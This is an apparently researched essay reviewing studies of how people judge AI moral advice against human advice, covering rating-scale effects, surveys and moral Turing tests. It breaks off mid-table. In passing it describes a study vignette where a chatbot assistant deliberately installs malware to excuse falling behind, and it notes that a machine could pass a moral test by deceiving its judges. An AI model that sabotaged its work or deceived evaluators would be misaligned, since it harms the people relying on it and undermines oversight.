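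The students in the robbery experiment showed no such reluctance. This may be because the crimes they considered were of different kinds, so a light sentence for robbery didn't suggest a relaxed attitude to the homicide before it. If the same reluctance applies to advice, a terrible human answer would do little to make a poor AI answer to the same problem look better, though it might still do so for a decent one.

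### Misdeeds in mild company

In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), the psychologist Allen Parducci reported that people judge the same misdeed more severely when it appears among mild misdeeds than among serious ones. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, took 16 acts from Parducci's work and had 81 students rate them individually. On a scale where higher numbers mean an act is less wrong, keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 8.79, pocketing a waitress's tip 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog 1.95. Pocketing the tip should therefore seem worse among acts like keeping the dime than among acts like poisoning the dog.

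Parducci explained such effects with a formula, which he sets out in a later paper, Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range from the worst item in the context to the best. F is the proportion of the other items that the item ranks above, and w is the weight people give to the range. Rank had a large effect in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* (2013), where people judged the same prison sentence about four times as strict when it was the second longest under consideration as when it was the fifth longest.

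The formula can be applied to an AI answer read after a single human one. Suppose a rater remembers four pieces of advice with merits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the AI's answer deserves a 5. The rater then reads either a careless human answer worth 0 or a saintly one worth 10, before rating the AI's answer from 1 to 7. With w at one half, the formula gives these ratings:

| Human answer read first | R | F | Rating of the AI's answer |
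|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Careless (0) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| Saintly (10) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.3 |

The AI's answer is identical in all three rows, but its rating changes by more than a point depending on which human answer the researcher chose, even though the rating question doesn't mention a human. The exact figures depend on what the rater remembers, and the rating would change less if the rater remembered many more examples.

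Parducci's formula also predicts that people with the same average winnings can give different average ratings, depending on how those winnings are distributed. In one experiment, participants turned over cards to win small sums of money and rated how satisfying each sum was from 1 to 7. Everyone's winnings averaged 14 cents a turn. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with the larger sums more frequent, and gave an average rating of 4.5. The other group won between 7 and 27 cents, with the smaller sums more frequent, and gave an average rating of 3.4. With w set at one half, the formula predicts averages of 4.5 and 3.5.

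An indirect comparison could go wrong in the same way if one group of raters sees only AI answers and another sees only human ones. Suppose the model usually writes good advice and occasionally writes something very bad, while people usually write mediocre advice and occasionally something excellent. If the two sets are equally good on average and cover equally wide ranges, the formula gives the model the higher average rating, so subtracting one average from the other would show a lead that doesn't exist.

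*How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war* (2026) reports nine experiments in which ratings on ordinary scales made a humiliating prank appear as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or more so. Presumably nobody believes this. People who rate a prank "very wrong" mean that it is very wrong for a prank, but the scale doesn't record that comparison. The absurd results disappeared when participants judged acts against an explicit moral benchmark, a method called magnitude estimation.

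The context can also change during a study. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when unethical requests became rare, participants began to see innocuous requests as unethical. In the same series of experiments, such shifts occurred even when the researchers warned participants about them or paid participants to resist them. If models produce fewer bad answers each year, raters may start to condemn answers they would once have accepted. Absolute ratings would then understate the improvement.

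### Moral for a machine

The idea of shifting standards comes from the psychologist Monica Biernat. She and her colleagues had people judge the heights of men and women in photographs. Estimates in feet and inches showed a clear difference between the sexes, but the difference was smaller on a scale from "short" to "tall". Raters were apparently comparing women with women and men with men.

"Very moral" has the same ambiguity when a rater says it of a machine. Suppose a rater expects advice worth 4 out of 10 from a chatbot and 6 from a person. Advice worth 5 would then be a pleasant surprise from the chatbot and a disappointment from the person. In an indirect comparison, the chatbot could therefore be rated higher for identical text. A direct comparison names the human as the referent, which should keep the standard the same, but some raters may use "more moral" to mean "more moral than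 I expected".

The standard could also shift against the machine. A rater might forgive a person for telling the friend to keep quiet, because people get nervous about reporting colleagues, but not excuse software for the same advice. Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz also found that people set a lower minimum standard of competence for groups they expected less of, but demanded more evidence before concluding that a member of such a group had the ability. By analogy, a rater might call one piece of AI advice "surprisingly good" and still refuse to call the AI moral after reading fifty. Raters could then score an AI's answers favorably but the AI itself unfavorably.

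### Who the typical human is

Raters who are asked about "a typical human" have to imagine that person for themselves. Most of the evidence on how people picture the average person's morals comes from asking them to compare that person with themselves.

Those comparisons are unflattering to the average person. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people believed on average that 84% of others illegally downloaded more software than they did, whereas accurate beliefs would average about 50%. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay had 270 people rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and competence. People know more about themselves than about others, so they may be right to rate others more cautiously, and Tappin and McKay tried to separate such reasonable differences from irrational ones. Virtually everyone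 still irrationally inflated their own moral qualities, and they inflated these more than their other qualities.

This shows a gap between the self and the average person, but raters could produce that gap by thinking too well of themselves, too badly of others, or both. Only an error about others would affect an AI's score against a typical human. Traits such as honesty have no agreed unit, so ratings alone can't show which of these explains the gap.

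Researchers can check predictions about behaviour against what people actually do. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell University students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of their peers would. Of the students, 83% said they would buy one, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so, but only 43% did. The students were far too optimistic about themselves and somewhat too optimistic about their peers. A "typical human" based on their predictions about peers would therefore be slightly too generous, whereas the self-comparisons seem to suggest it would be too harsh.

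Beliefs about moral decline suggest that people set the human baseline too low. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert combined surveys and new studies covering more than 12 million people. People in at least 60 countries believed that morality was declining, and had believed so for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality did not fall over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear disproportionately about bad behaviour in the present, while bad memories lose their force faster than good ones. They also found that people saw less decline, or none, among those they knew personally, so a rater who pictures a stranger may set a lower standard than one who pictures a friend. The stable ratings show that people are wrong about the trend, but not whether they judged their contemporaries accurately.

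Birnbaum's main experiments suggest one way that people's picture of a typical human could become too harsh. He asked students to give each pair of misdeeds a single rating. The separate ratings for pocketing the tip and poisoning the dog average 3.4, but students tended to rate such mismatched pairs below the average, closer to the worse act. If raters build their typical human from a mixture of remembered conduct, the worst conduct may have a disproportionate influence. However, Birnbaum tested only pairs of bad acts, and people also remember kind ones.

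Some raters may not see themselves as a good guide to what is typical. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* asked people how common their own moral profile was, and one version paid a bonus for the right answer. People overestimated how unusual they were. The research was about using AI to judge human morals, so it doesn't measure how people judge an AI's morals, but it gives another reason to expect raters to picture a typical human as unlike themselves.

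The effect of misjudging the typical human depends on how much weight raters give the human side of the comparison. In the earlier equation, C = aT − bR, a rater who imagines the human as u points worse than the truth raises the AI's score by b × u. With the illustrative weight of b = 0.29, a one-point error adds 0.29 points. Raters who neglect the referent therefore carry less of this error into their scores than raters who weigh both sides properly.

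Researchers cannot detect this error by swapping the target and the referent if raters weigh both sides equally, because the AI gains as much in one order as the human loses in the other. They could instead ask raters what proportion of people would tell the friend to keep quiet about the taxi fares, then count how many actually give that advice.

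## Surveys that ask how moral AI is compared with a human

Some surveys ask people how moral AI is without showing them anything an AI has written, so raters have to imagine both the AI and the human. Unlike the experiments with soaps, quizzes and crimes, these surveys make AI the target.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked people about the same AI on an absolute scale and a comparative one. Their nine studies, with 3,895 participants from the UK, tested whether people assume that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. The choice of scale was a side issue for them, but their results are the best available evidence of how it affects people's answers.

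### The same AI on two scales

In Pilot A, 331 people read one of two accounts of what experts expect from AI. In the optimistic account, experts predicted that AI would become far more intelligent than any human, and in the pessimistic one, they predicted that it would never be smart in the way people are. Neither account mentioned morals. Participants then rated how moral AI would be in the near future, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They also rated how moral it would be compared with a human, from −3 ("much less than human") through 0 ("equal to human") to +3 ("much more than human").

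The optimistic group averaged 3.20 on the first scale and −1.16 on the second. The pessimistic group averaged 2.57 and −1.65. Both groups therefore expected AI to be less moral than a human, although the prospect of a smarter AI reduced the gap.

Pilot B asked 374 people about a fictional system called OmegaAI. Some read that it had identified a promising vaccine in minutes, and others read that its suggestions made almost no biological sense. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this story mixes intelligence with benefit, because finding a vaccine is also a good deed. In Pilots C and D, people rated OmegaAI, read about a breakthrough that made it either far more intelligent or far more moral, and rated it again.

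| Pilot and story | How moral, 1 to 7 | Effect size | Compared with a human, −3 to +3 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pessimistic or optimistic experts | 2.57 or 3.20 | 0.48 | −1.65 or −1.16 | 0.40 |
| B: poor or impressive AI | 2.72 or 3.65 | 0.63 | −1.60 or −0.76 | 0.59 |
| C: AI becomes more intelligent | 3.22 to 3.46 | 0.22 | −1.00 to −0.77 | 0.23 |
| C: AI becomes more moral | 3.18 to 5.08 | 1.34 | −1.14 to +0.42 | 1.07 |
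| D: AI becomes more intelligent | 2.68 to 3.12 | 0.38 | −1.55 to −1.11 | 0.45 |
| D: AI becomes more moral | 2.49 to 4.67 | 1.35 | −1.65 to −0.11 | 1.17 |

The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which puts both scales in the same unit. Pilots C and D use the standard deviation of people's individual changes, so their figures can be compared across a row but not with those of Pilots A and B. When the story was about intelligence, the effects on the two scales were within 0.08 of each other, so a researcher who only wanted to know whether a more intelligent AI seems more moral could have used either scale. When the story was about morality, the effect was somewhat smaller on the comparative scale.

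The two scales gave different results once, for intelligence. In Pilot C, people who read that OmegaAI had become more moral hardly changed their absolute rating of its intelligence. It went from 4.90 to 5.02, which could be chance. Their comparative rating rose from 0.03 to 0.67, which is clearly more than chance. The wording may have caused this rather than the scale, because the absolute question defined intelligence as reasoning, solving problems and acquiring knowledge, while the comparative question didn't define it. The two questions about morality differed in the same way.

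The close match on morality is weak evidence that people compared OmegaAI with a human, because the stories changed only the AI. A rater who made the comparison would give a higher mark after reading that OmegaAI had improved, but so would a rater who forgot the human and marked how good OmegaAI seemed, which is conflation. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change what raters believe about humans, for instance by telling half of them that people behave worse than they had supposed. Only raters who were making the comparison should then change their marks. The match may also be partly due to every participant answering both questions, since some may have kept their answers consistent.

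### A human called Tom

An indirect comparison needs a human rated on the same 1-to-7 scale, which the main studies included but the pilots didn't. In Studies 1a (695 participants) and 1b (739 participants), some people rated OmegaAI and others rated a man called Tom. Everyone gave both an absolute rating and a comparison with the average person.

In Study 1b, some participants read that Tom, who had very low intelligence, took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent. His morals still seemed ordinary. Participants rated them 3.99 before the pill and 4.22 after it. They also placed him 0.20 below the average person before the pill and 0.19 above after it, so an average person would presumably have scored about 4.1.

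That allows a rough indirect comparison. OmegaAI's morality averaged 2.43 before a similar boost to its intelligence and 3.54 after it. Subtracting 4.1 gives gaps of about −1.7 and −0.6. When participants compared OmegaAI with the average person directly, the gaps were −1.62 and −0.54, so the two methods give nearly the same results.

This isn't reassuring, because 4.1 is so close to 4, the middle of the absolute scale. A rater who ignored the average person and marked the same position on both scales would in effect be subtracting 4, which gives −1.57 and −0.46 and fits the direct ratings about as well. In the earlier equation, C = aT − bR, a human whose merit is close to neutral contributes almost nothing whatever the weight b, so we can't tell from these figures whether raters neglected the human.

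Agents with excellent morals are more informative, because for them simple copying fails.

| Agent described as highly moral | How moral, 1 to 7 | Same position on the comparative scale | Actual comparative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaAI, Pilot C | 5.08 | +1.08 | +0.42 |
| OmegaAI, Pilot D | 4.67 | +0.67 | −0.11 |
| OmegaAI, Study 1a | 5.86 | +1.86 | +0.79 |
| OmegaAI, Study 1b | 5.50 | +1.50 | +0.89 |
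| Tom, Study 1a | 6.50 | +2.50 | +2.17 |
| Tom, Study 1b | 6.14 | +2.14 | +1.86 |

Tom's comparative ratings are about 0.3 below the copied position, and OmegaAI's are 0.6 to 1.1 below it. In Pilot D, people read that OmegaAI was "rapidly becoming super moral" and rated it above the middle of the absolute scale, but still rated it only as moral as a human.

Shifting standards would produce this pattern, since only the comparative question holds the AI to a human standard. Myers and Everett raise a similar possibility, that people read the middle of the general scale as an average AI when rating AI and as an average human when rating Tom. They reply that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because they compare a cleverer AI with a less clever one. That defends their own claim well, but it doesn't show how far AI is behind people. In Study 1a the highly moral OmegaAI was 0.64 points behind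 the highly moral Tom on the absolute scale and 1.38 behind on the comparative one.

Those two gaps have other possible explanations. Tom's score of 6.50 was close to the top of the absolute scale, which may have reduced the difference on that scale. People may also dislike ranking a machine far above humanity, whatever they think of its conduct.

A better test would randomly assign people to answer either the absolute or the comparative question about the same AI. A brief search found no such experiment on AI morality.

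### "A human" or "the average human"

The comparative question in the pilots used the phrase "a human", but the tables of results use "average human" and the text sometimes uses "typical human". For the main studies, Myers and Everett changed the wording of the question to "average person", which reads more naturally when the target is Tom.

These phrases may bring different people to mind. A rater who reads "a human" could think of a particular person they respect, whereas "average" sounds below the middle to many people, so "a human" may be the harder standard for an AI to meet. Raters can also read "a human" as calling for a comparison between humans and machines as kinds of thing. Someone who believes no machine can be moral in the human sense might then answer −3 however well they expected the AI to behave.

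The results show little sign that the change mattered. In Pilot B, which used the wording "a human", the less and more intelligent versions of OmegaAI averaged −1.60 and −0.76. In Study 1a, which used "average person", they averaged −1.51 and −0.76. But the two studies also used different stories, which could have hidden an effect of the wording.

The meaning of "moral" in the question may matter more. Study 2a replaced the single question about morality with three about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and three about moral motivation, such as wanting to help. A highly intelligent OmegaAI then averaged −0.04 on competence and −0.03 on motivation, level with the average person. The study also defined intelligence differently, as the ability to achieve one's goals, so the new questions may not account for the whole change from −0.76.

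### One scale for people, chatbots and chimpanzees

A low morality rating for a machine is ambiguous because it could mean that the machine is immoral, like a cruel person, or that it has no morality at all, like a toaster. In Study 1a, people who read that OmegaAI was very low in morality rated its morals 2.76, while those who read only that it was very low in intelligence rated them 2.55. Myers and Everett suggest that people may see an immoral AI as unable to grasp moral principles, whereas they see an immoral human as malicious.

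Surveys in which people rate many entities on the same scale provide some evidence on this. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 American adults short descriptions and pictures of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including animals, a corporation and a plate. Each person rated a random 13 of the 26. They rated moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, by answering two questions on a scale from 0 to 100: how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far the entity would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

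An adult human averaged 94.28. The AI systems ranged from 23.20 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 54.58 for a Tesla self-driving car. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat. Participants did not have to compare a machine with a person, but subtracting the AI averages from the human average gives gaps of roughly 40 to 71 points.

These gaps don't measure differences in goodness. A murderer has full moral agency, and the Tesla's high score isn't praise. But the results make it plausible that some people who call AI "less moral than a human" mean that morality applies to it less. The common scale doesn't remove context effects either. By Parducci's formula, including plates and rocks in the set should raise the ratings of every AI system, compared with a survey that asked only about AI and people.

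*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) came closer to measuring conduct. In its first study, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant at work. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of that kind in general were to do various good and bad things.

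Averaged over both stories, human assistants scored 4.71 for good actions and chatbots scored 4.36. For bad actions, human assistants scored 3.11 and chatbots 3.32. Chatbots came out worse on both, but by only 0.35 and 0.21 points. Some of the actions don't suit a chatbot, such as saving someone in danger at the risk of getting hurt. Each participant also rated only one kind of assistant, so people could have applied different standards to the two.

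In all three surveys, people rate AI below humans, but the gap ranges from a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale to most of a 100-point scale. The surveys' formats may not explain this variation, because one survey is about morality in general, another about responsibility and the third about likely behaviour.

### Opinions about AI in general

None of these answers is good evidence about how a particular system behaves. Participants in Pilot A changed their rating of AI relative to a human by about half a point after reading a passage that contained no information about moral conduct. People who said they knew more about AI rated its intelligence higher, but their ratings of its morality did not differ significantly from other people's. Some difference would be likely if people were learning how well AI systems behave from their experience with them.

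The term "AI" is also too broad. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked 587 Americans to judge 100 uses of AI, and their judgments ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Participants' perceptions of risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together explained over 90% of the variation. Whether a use is acceptable is a different question from whether a system is moral, but a person asked about "AI" could have any of these uses in mind. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), Everett, Claessens and colleagues similarly say that trust "is not one thing" and varies with the system, the person and the setting.

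One AI system's behaviour can also change the reputation of others. In the first study by Manoli and colleagues, reading about the saboteur chatbot raised the rating of chatbots in general for bad actions from 2.74 to 3.93. The rating for human assistants also rose, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the two increases did not differ significantly. A second study, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. This time, Ezal's misconduct damaged the reputation of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not that of humans in general when Ezal was a human. A scandal at one company could therefore lower the survey score of another company's model, even if that model's answers stayed the same.

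In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), readers who did not know the source of moral passages rated those by a computer as better than those by humans. A person could share that preference and, without contradiction, still say in a survey that AI is less moral than a human, because judging a piece of writing is different from judging a kind of machine.

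## Experiments in which people judge human and AI moral writing

Unlike people answering the surveys, the readers who preferred a computer's moral passages could see the writing they were judging. Such experiments also usually compare the AI's answer with an actual human answer rather than with the typical human. Several build on a proposal that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in 2000.

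### The Comparative Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if judges can't tell its side of a conversation from a person's. Allen and his co-authors considered restricting the conversation to morality, which would let researchers test a machine without first agreeing on an ethical theory. But a machine could fail this Moral Turing Test by behaving recognisably better than people do, so they proposed the Comparative Moral Turing Test. A judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did in morally significant situations, without knowing which is which, and says whether one is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges don't find it less moral than the human.

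An AI that ties with the human therefore passes, no matter how badly both behaved. The proposal was also about actions, but the experiments so far have mostly used short pieces of writing, and a system can write a good paragraph on why fraud is wrong and still help someone commit it.

Critics argued in 2016 that imitation is a poor basis for any moral test, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by giving an acceptable answer for inadequate reasons, and a machine that could do much better than people wouldn't need to. They preferred verification, in which designers open the system's reasoning to inspection so that others can check how it will behave. The comparative version avoids part of this objection, because the machine doesn't have to sound human. The rest still applies, because the judge sees only the output and the human's performance still sets the pass mark. Philosophers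 still debate the wider idea. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test* in 2024, Diane Proudfoot replied, and Bohn answered her the following year.

### GPT-4 against 68 undergraduates

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of moral Turing tests. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters picked the best student answers. GPT-4, then the strongest model behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first response to each.

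A sample of 286 American adults then read the ten pairs of passages side by side, with no source labels. For each pair they answered ten questions, including which responder was more morally virtuous and which response they agreed with more. They could choose either passage or "no preference". The researchers varied which side GPT-4's passage appeared on and did not mention AI. When participants were later asked who had written the passages, only seven guessed that a machine had written any.

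A participant's net preference on a question is the number of pairs in which they chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student, so it ranges from −10 to +10. It converts into a win rate if each "no preference" counts as half a win for each side.

| Quality | Average net preference for GPT-4 | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 65% |
| More rational | 2.40 | 62% |
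| Agree with more | 2.10 | 61% |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 58% |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 56% |
| More fair | 1.12 | 56% |
| Better person | 1.08 | 55% |
| Less emotional | 0.34 | 52% |
| Less biased | 0.21 | 51% |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | 50% |

The last three results could easily be due to chance once we allow for the number of questions. GPT-4 led on the other seven, so it passed the comparative test by these standards. But its largest leads were on intelligence and rationality. Readers preferred it about 56% of the time on the questions closest to moral character, such as virtue, fairness and being a better person.

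Aharoni and colleagues also averaged each participant's ten scores into one measure of overall quality. The median was 1.4 in GPT-4's favour, equivalent to a win rate of 57%. Yet the effect size was 0.64, which is large by the usual conventions. Both figures are correct because they measure different things.

The effect size comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks participants by how far their score is from zero, ignoring the direction, and then adds up the ranks on each side. If the two sources were equally popular, participants who leaned towards the students would hold about half of the total. They held only about an eighth of it. The researchers then divided the resulting z-score by the square root of the number of participants:

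r = 10.88 / √286 = 0.64

The effect size depends only on the order of the scores. If we divided every participant's score by ten, the median lead would shrink to 0.14 of a pair, but the effect size would still be 0.64. The effect size therefore shows that a large majority of participants leaned towards GPT-4, while the median lead of 1.4 pairs shows that they typically did not lean very far. A headline based on the effect size would suggest a much more one-sided contest than one based on the median lead.

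The score of 1.4 is also ambiguous. A participant who saw a difference in every pair would reach it by choosing GPT-4 in about 5.7 of the ten pairs and the student in 4.3. Another who mostly saw no difference could get nearly the same score by choosing GPT-4 once or twice and answering "no preference" for the rest.

All 286 participants also read the same ten pairs. With that many participants, it is very likely that other Americans would lean the same way on these pairs, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 would beat students on ten different acts. The choice of acts matters, since GPT-4's lead was larger on the moral offences (a median of 0.9 out of 5) than on the breaches of convention (0.4 out of 5).

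### What a preference leaves out

This design largely avoids the distortion that arises when people give extra credit to the target of a comparison. A question such as "Which responder is more morally virtuous?" makes neither passage the target, and GPT-4's passage appeared on different sides of the screen for different participants. The extra credit therefore can't explain GPT-4's lead, though it might explain a high score against "a typical human".

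Like any win rate, though, the result doesn't show how good either passage is. In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both call the act wrong. The student's reason is that the robber hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction, and GPT-4's is that he threatened the victim's life and violated his right to safety and autonomy. A reader may think that both answers are excellent, or that both are platitudes, and choose GPT-4's in either case. The "no preference" option doesn't help, since people can pick it for two good answers, two bad ones, or two they don't make the effort to tell apart. Even the question about agreement is relative, because a reader can agree with one passage more than the other and still reject both.

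The same participants were less favorable toward machines when asked about them in general. At the end of the study, they rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The average was 2.62, a little below the midpoint, "somewhat". They were also fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.38 on a similar scale.

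Participants' doubts about AI's morals are compatible with their blind ratings, because the later question was about computers in general and the ratings were of ten pairs of paragraphs. Participants also didn't know how often they had chosen the machine, because the researchers never told them. Neither result can substitute for the other, since a researcher would have reported doubt about AI's morals after running only the survey question, but that AI was ahead after running only the blind comparison.

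### Was it the style?

After the blind ratings, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. They succeeded more often than chance in nine of the ten pairs, so GPT-4 failed the ordinary Moral Turing Test after passing the comparative one. When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

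If readers could recognise GPT-4 by its prose, they could also have rated its answers higher because of that prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues that they did. Aharoni and colleagues had already accepted in their original paper that style and content might be hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a passage means and therefore how good it is.

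GPT-4's first attempts were much longer than the students' answers, so the researchers told it to be direct and to use no more than 600 characters. Its passages still averaged 405 characters, a quarter more than the students' 324, and even its shortest passage (331 characters) was longer than the students' average. The researchers also corrected the grammar in both sets and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which removed some differences in style but not the difference in length.

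Longer passages have room for more reasons, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. In the robbery pair, GPT-4 names a right that the robber violated, while the student calls the victim hard-working, although the scenario doesn't mention his job. A careful reader could prefer GPT-4's answer for those reasons alone. But another reader could choose it because "personal autonomy" sounds educated, and both readers would give the same response. Seeing the passages side by side may make differences in either reasoning or wording seem larger.

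The best evidence on this comes from *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), in which readers saw one answer at a time. The study used 60 scenarios from research on moral dilemmas. Some were everyday choices with no moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five, or personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five. For each scenario, the study collected yes-or-no verdicts with short justifications from 30 people and from 30 runs of each of two models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. New participants then each read roughly 45 answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

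The models wrote longer answers with fewer typing errors and used the first person less. All three features strongly influenced readers' guesses about the source, but none had a detectable effect on agreement with the original answers. This is evidence against the simple theory that people agree with whatever is longer and tidier. It is weaker evidence against the reply to Aharoni and colleagues, because agreeing with an answer is different from calling its writer more virtuous, and someone who reads a single answer has no other answer to compare its length with.

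Garcia and colleagues also changed the style directly by having a model rewrite davinci-002's justifications in simple language, in under 120 characters and with occasional spelling mistakes, using real human answers as examples. With these versions, readers no longer leaned towards the AI's answers to personal dilemmas. The researchers inferred that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

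Style could well explain part of GPT-4's lead over the students, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Davinci-002 had no statistically clear lead on personal dilemmas before the rewrite, so there was little advantage to remove. The test that did find a difference compared three sets of answers, one of them from a different model, davinci-003. Cutting an argument to 120 characters also removes some of its content. None of these experiments held the reasons fixed and changed only the prose.

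### Changing the human

Aharoni describes the human side of his comparison as a "typical, college-educated American" in Dolan (2024), *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*. This description seems both generous and unfair to typical Americans, in different ways.

The human baseline is generous because the students' answers were not typical even of students. They were selected using two raters' scores for length, whether they gave a moral reason, how far the rater agreed with them, and general quality. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve and the raters measured it perfectly, the best of 68 is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The raters' scale was much cruder than that, so the selected answers' real advantage was smaller. Still, GPT-4's first drafts beat them, and its lead over randomly chosen answers would probably have been bigger.

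The comparison is unfair because the human writers were undergraduates at the start of a philosophy course, answering ten questions in a few sentences each, and nobody was relying on their answers. Someone whose friend really needed advice about a colleague's taxi fares might take more trouble, and an older person might have more to say. Most participants noticed some of this, since 153 of the 286 guessed that undergraduates had written the passages.

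In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared AI with two human baselines. They compared a GPT model's moral justifications with those of a representative sample of Americans, and GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Ordinary Americans rated the AI higher in both comparisons. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

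The AI beat the public and did not lose to a professional, which is evidence that these results don't depend entirely on weak human opponents. But the two human baselines differed in more than skill. A survey respondent justifies a judgment to a researcher, while a columnist advises a particular reader and has to keep all the others interested. Appiah may include a digression because it makes a better column, and a judge who wants clear advice may mark him down for it.

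The choice of judges matters as well. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating "the average judgment of crowd workers casually evaluating a situation" as more reliable than Appiah's. This objection is fair if the study is read as showing that GPT-4o is the better ethicist, but it has less force against the title's claim, which is about perceived expertise. Ordinary people are the right judges of whose advice people will find convincing, but when the question is whose advice is right, they may be unable to see what a trained philosopher does better, just as most listeners can't distinguish a very good violinist from a great one.

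Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke, of the Wharton School, had already compared GPT-4 with the same column in 2023. Online participants, business students and a panel of experts rated how useful each piece of advice was, and their ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly. When asked to choose between the two, the online participants slightly but significantly preferred GPT-4's advice, while the students and experts showed no clear preference.

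The online participants, like the judge model in the expenses case, rated the two kinds of advice about equally but favored the AI's when they had to choose. Both results can be right. Suppose that raters find the AI's advice better by 0.1 points on average, and that this difference varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4. On a scale of whole numbers, most of them will give both pieces of advice the same mark. If they have to choose, about 60% will pick the AI's, so its lead will look larger than it does in the ratings.

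| AI system | Human baseline | What the judges preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Aharoni and colleagues) | Best-rated answers from 68 undergraduates | GPT-4 on seven of ten qualities |
| A GPT model (Dillion and colleagues) | Representative sample of Americans | The model |
| GPT-4o (Dillion and colleagues) | Newspaper ethicist | GPT-4o, slightly |
| GPT-4 (Terwiesch and Meincke) | The same ethicist | No clear difference in ratings; GPT-4 slightly in online participants' choices |
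| Davinci-002 and davinci-003 (Garcia and colleagues) | 30 people recruited online | Humans on everyday choices; the AI on personal dilemmas |

The leads are smaller against the professional, as we would expect if the judges were responding to quality at all. But the models, tasks and questions change from row to row along with the human baseline, so we can't tell how much of the lead each step up in human skill would remove. All of these models are also several generations old, while human skill has not improved in the meantime.

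The last row is the exception. The people were not experts, yet they did better than the models on everyday choices. The models' lead on personal dilemmas was statistically clear only for davinci-003, and its verdicts may account for much of that lead. Davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing one person to save several less often than people did, and readers tended to disagree with answers that talked about saving lives in this way. Since the measure of agreement included the verdict, a model could score well by rejecting the sacrifice more often, even if its reasons were no better than those people gave.

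### When readers suspect a machine

Aharoni and colleagues did not tell their readers during the ratings that AI had written some of the answers. Garcia and colleagues told theirs from the start and paid them for each correct guess about which answers came from AI. The answers had no source labels, but readers were in effect labeling them themselves, and they guessed correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003.

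This let the researchers group the answers both by who wrote them and by who the reader thought wrote them. The numbers below are Cohen's d for the difference in agreement, with both models combined.

| Type of scenario | By true source | By believed source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice | Humans ahead, 0.58 | Humans ahead, 0.67 |
| Impersonal dilemma | No clear difference, 0.19 | Humans ahead, 0.31 |
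| Personal dilemma | AI ahead, 0.49 | Humans ahead, 0.50 |

On personal dilemmas, readers agreed more with answers that AI had written and less with answers that they believed AI had written. That sounds impossible, but it follows easily from imperfect guessing. Suppose readers judge 100 AI answers and 100 human ones and guess the source correctly 70% of the time. Their agreement depends on both the true source and their guess:

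| | Believed human | Believed AI |
|---|---|---|
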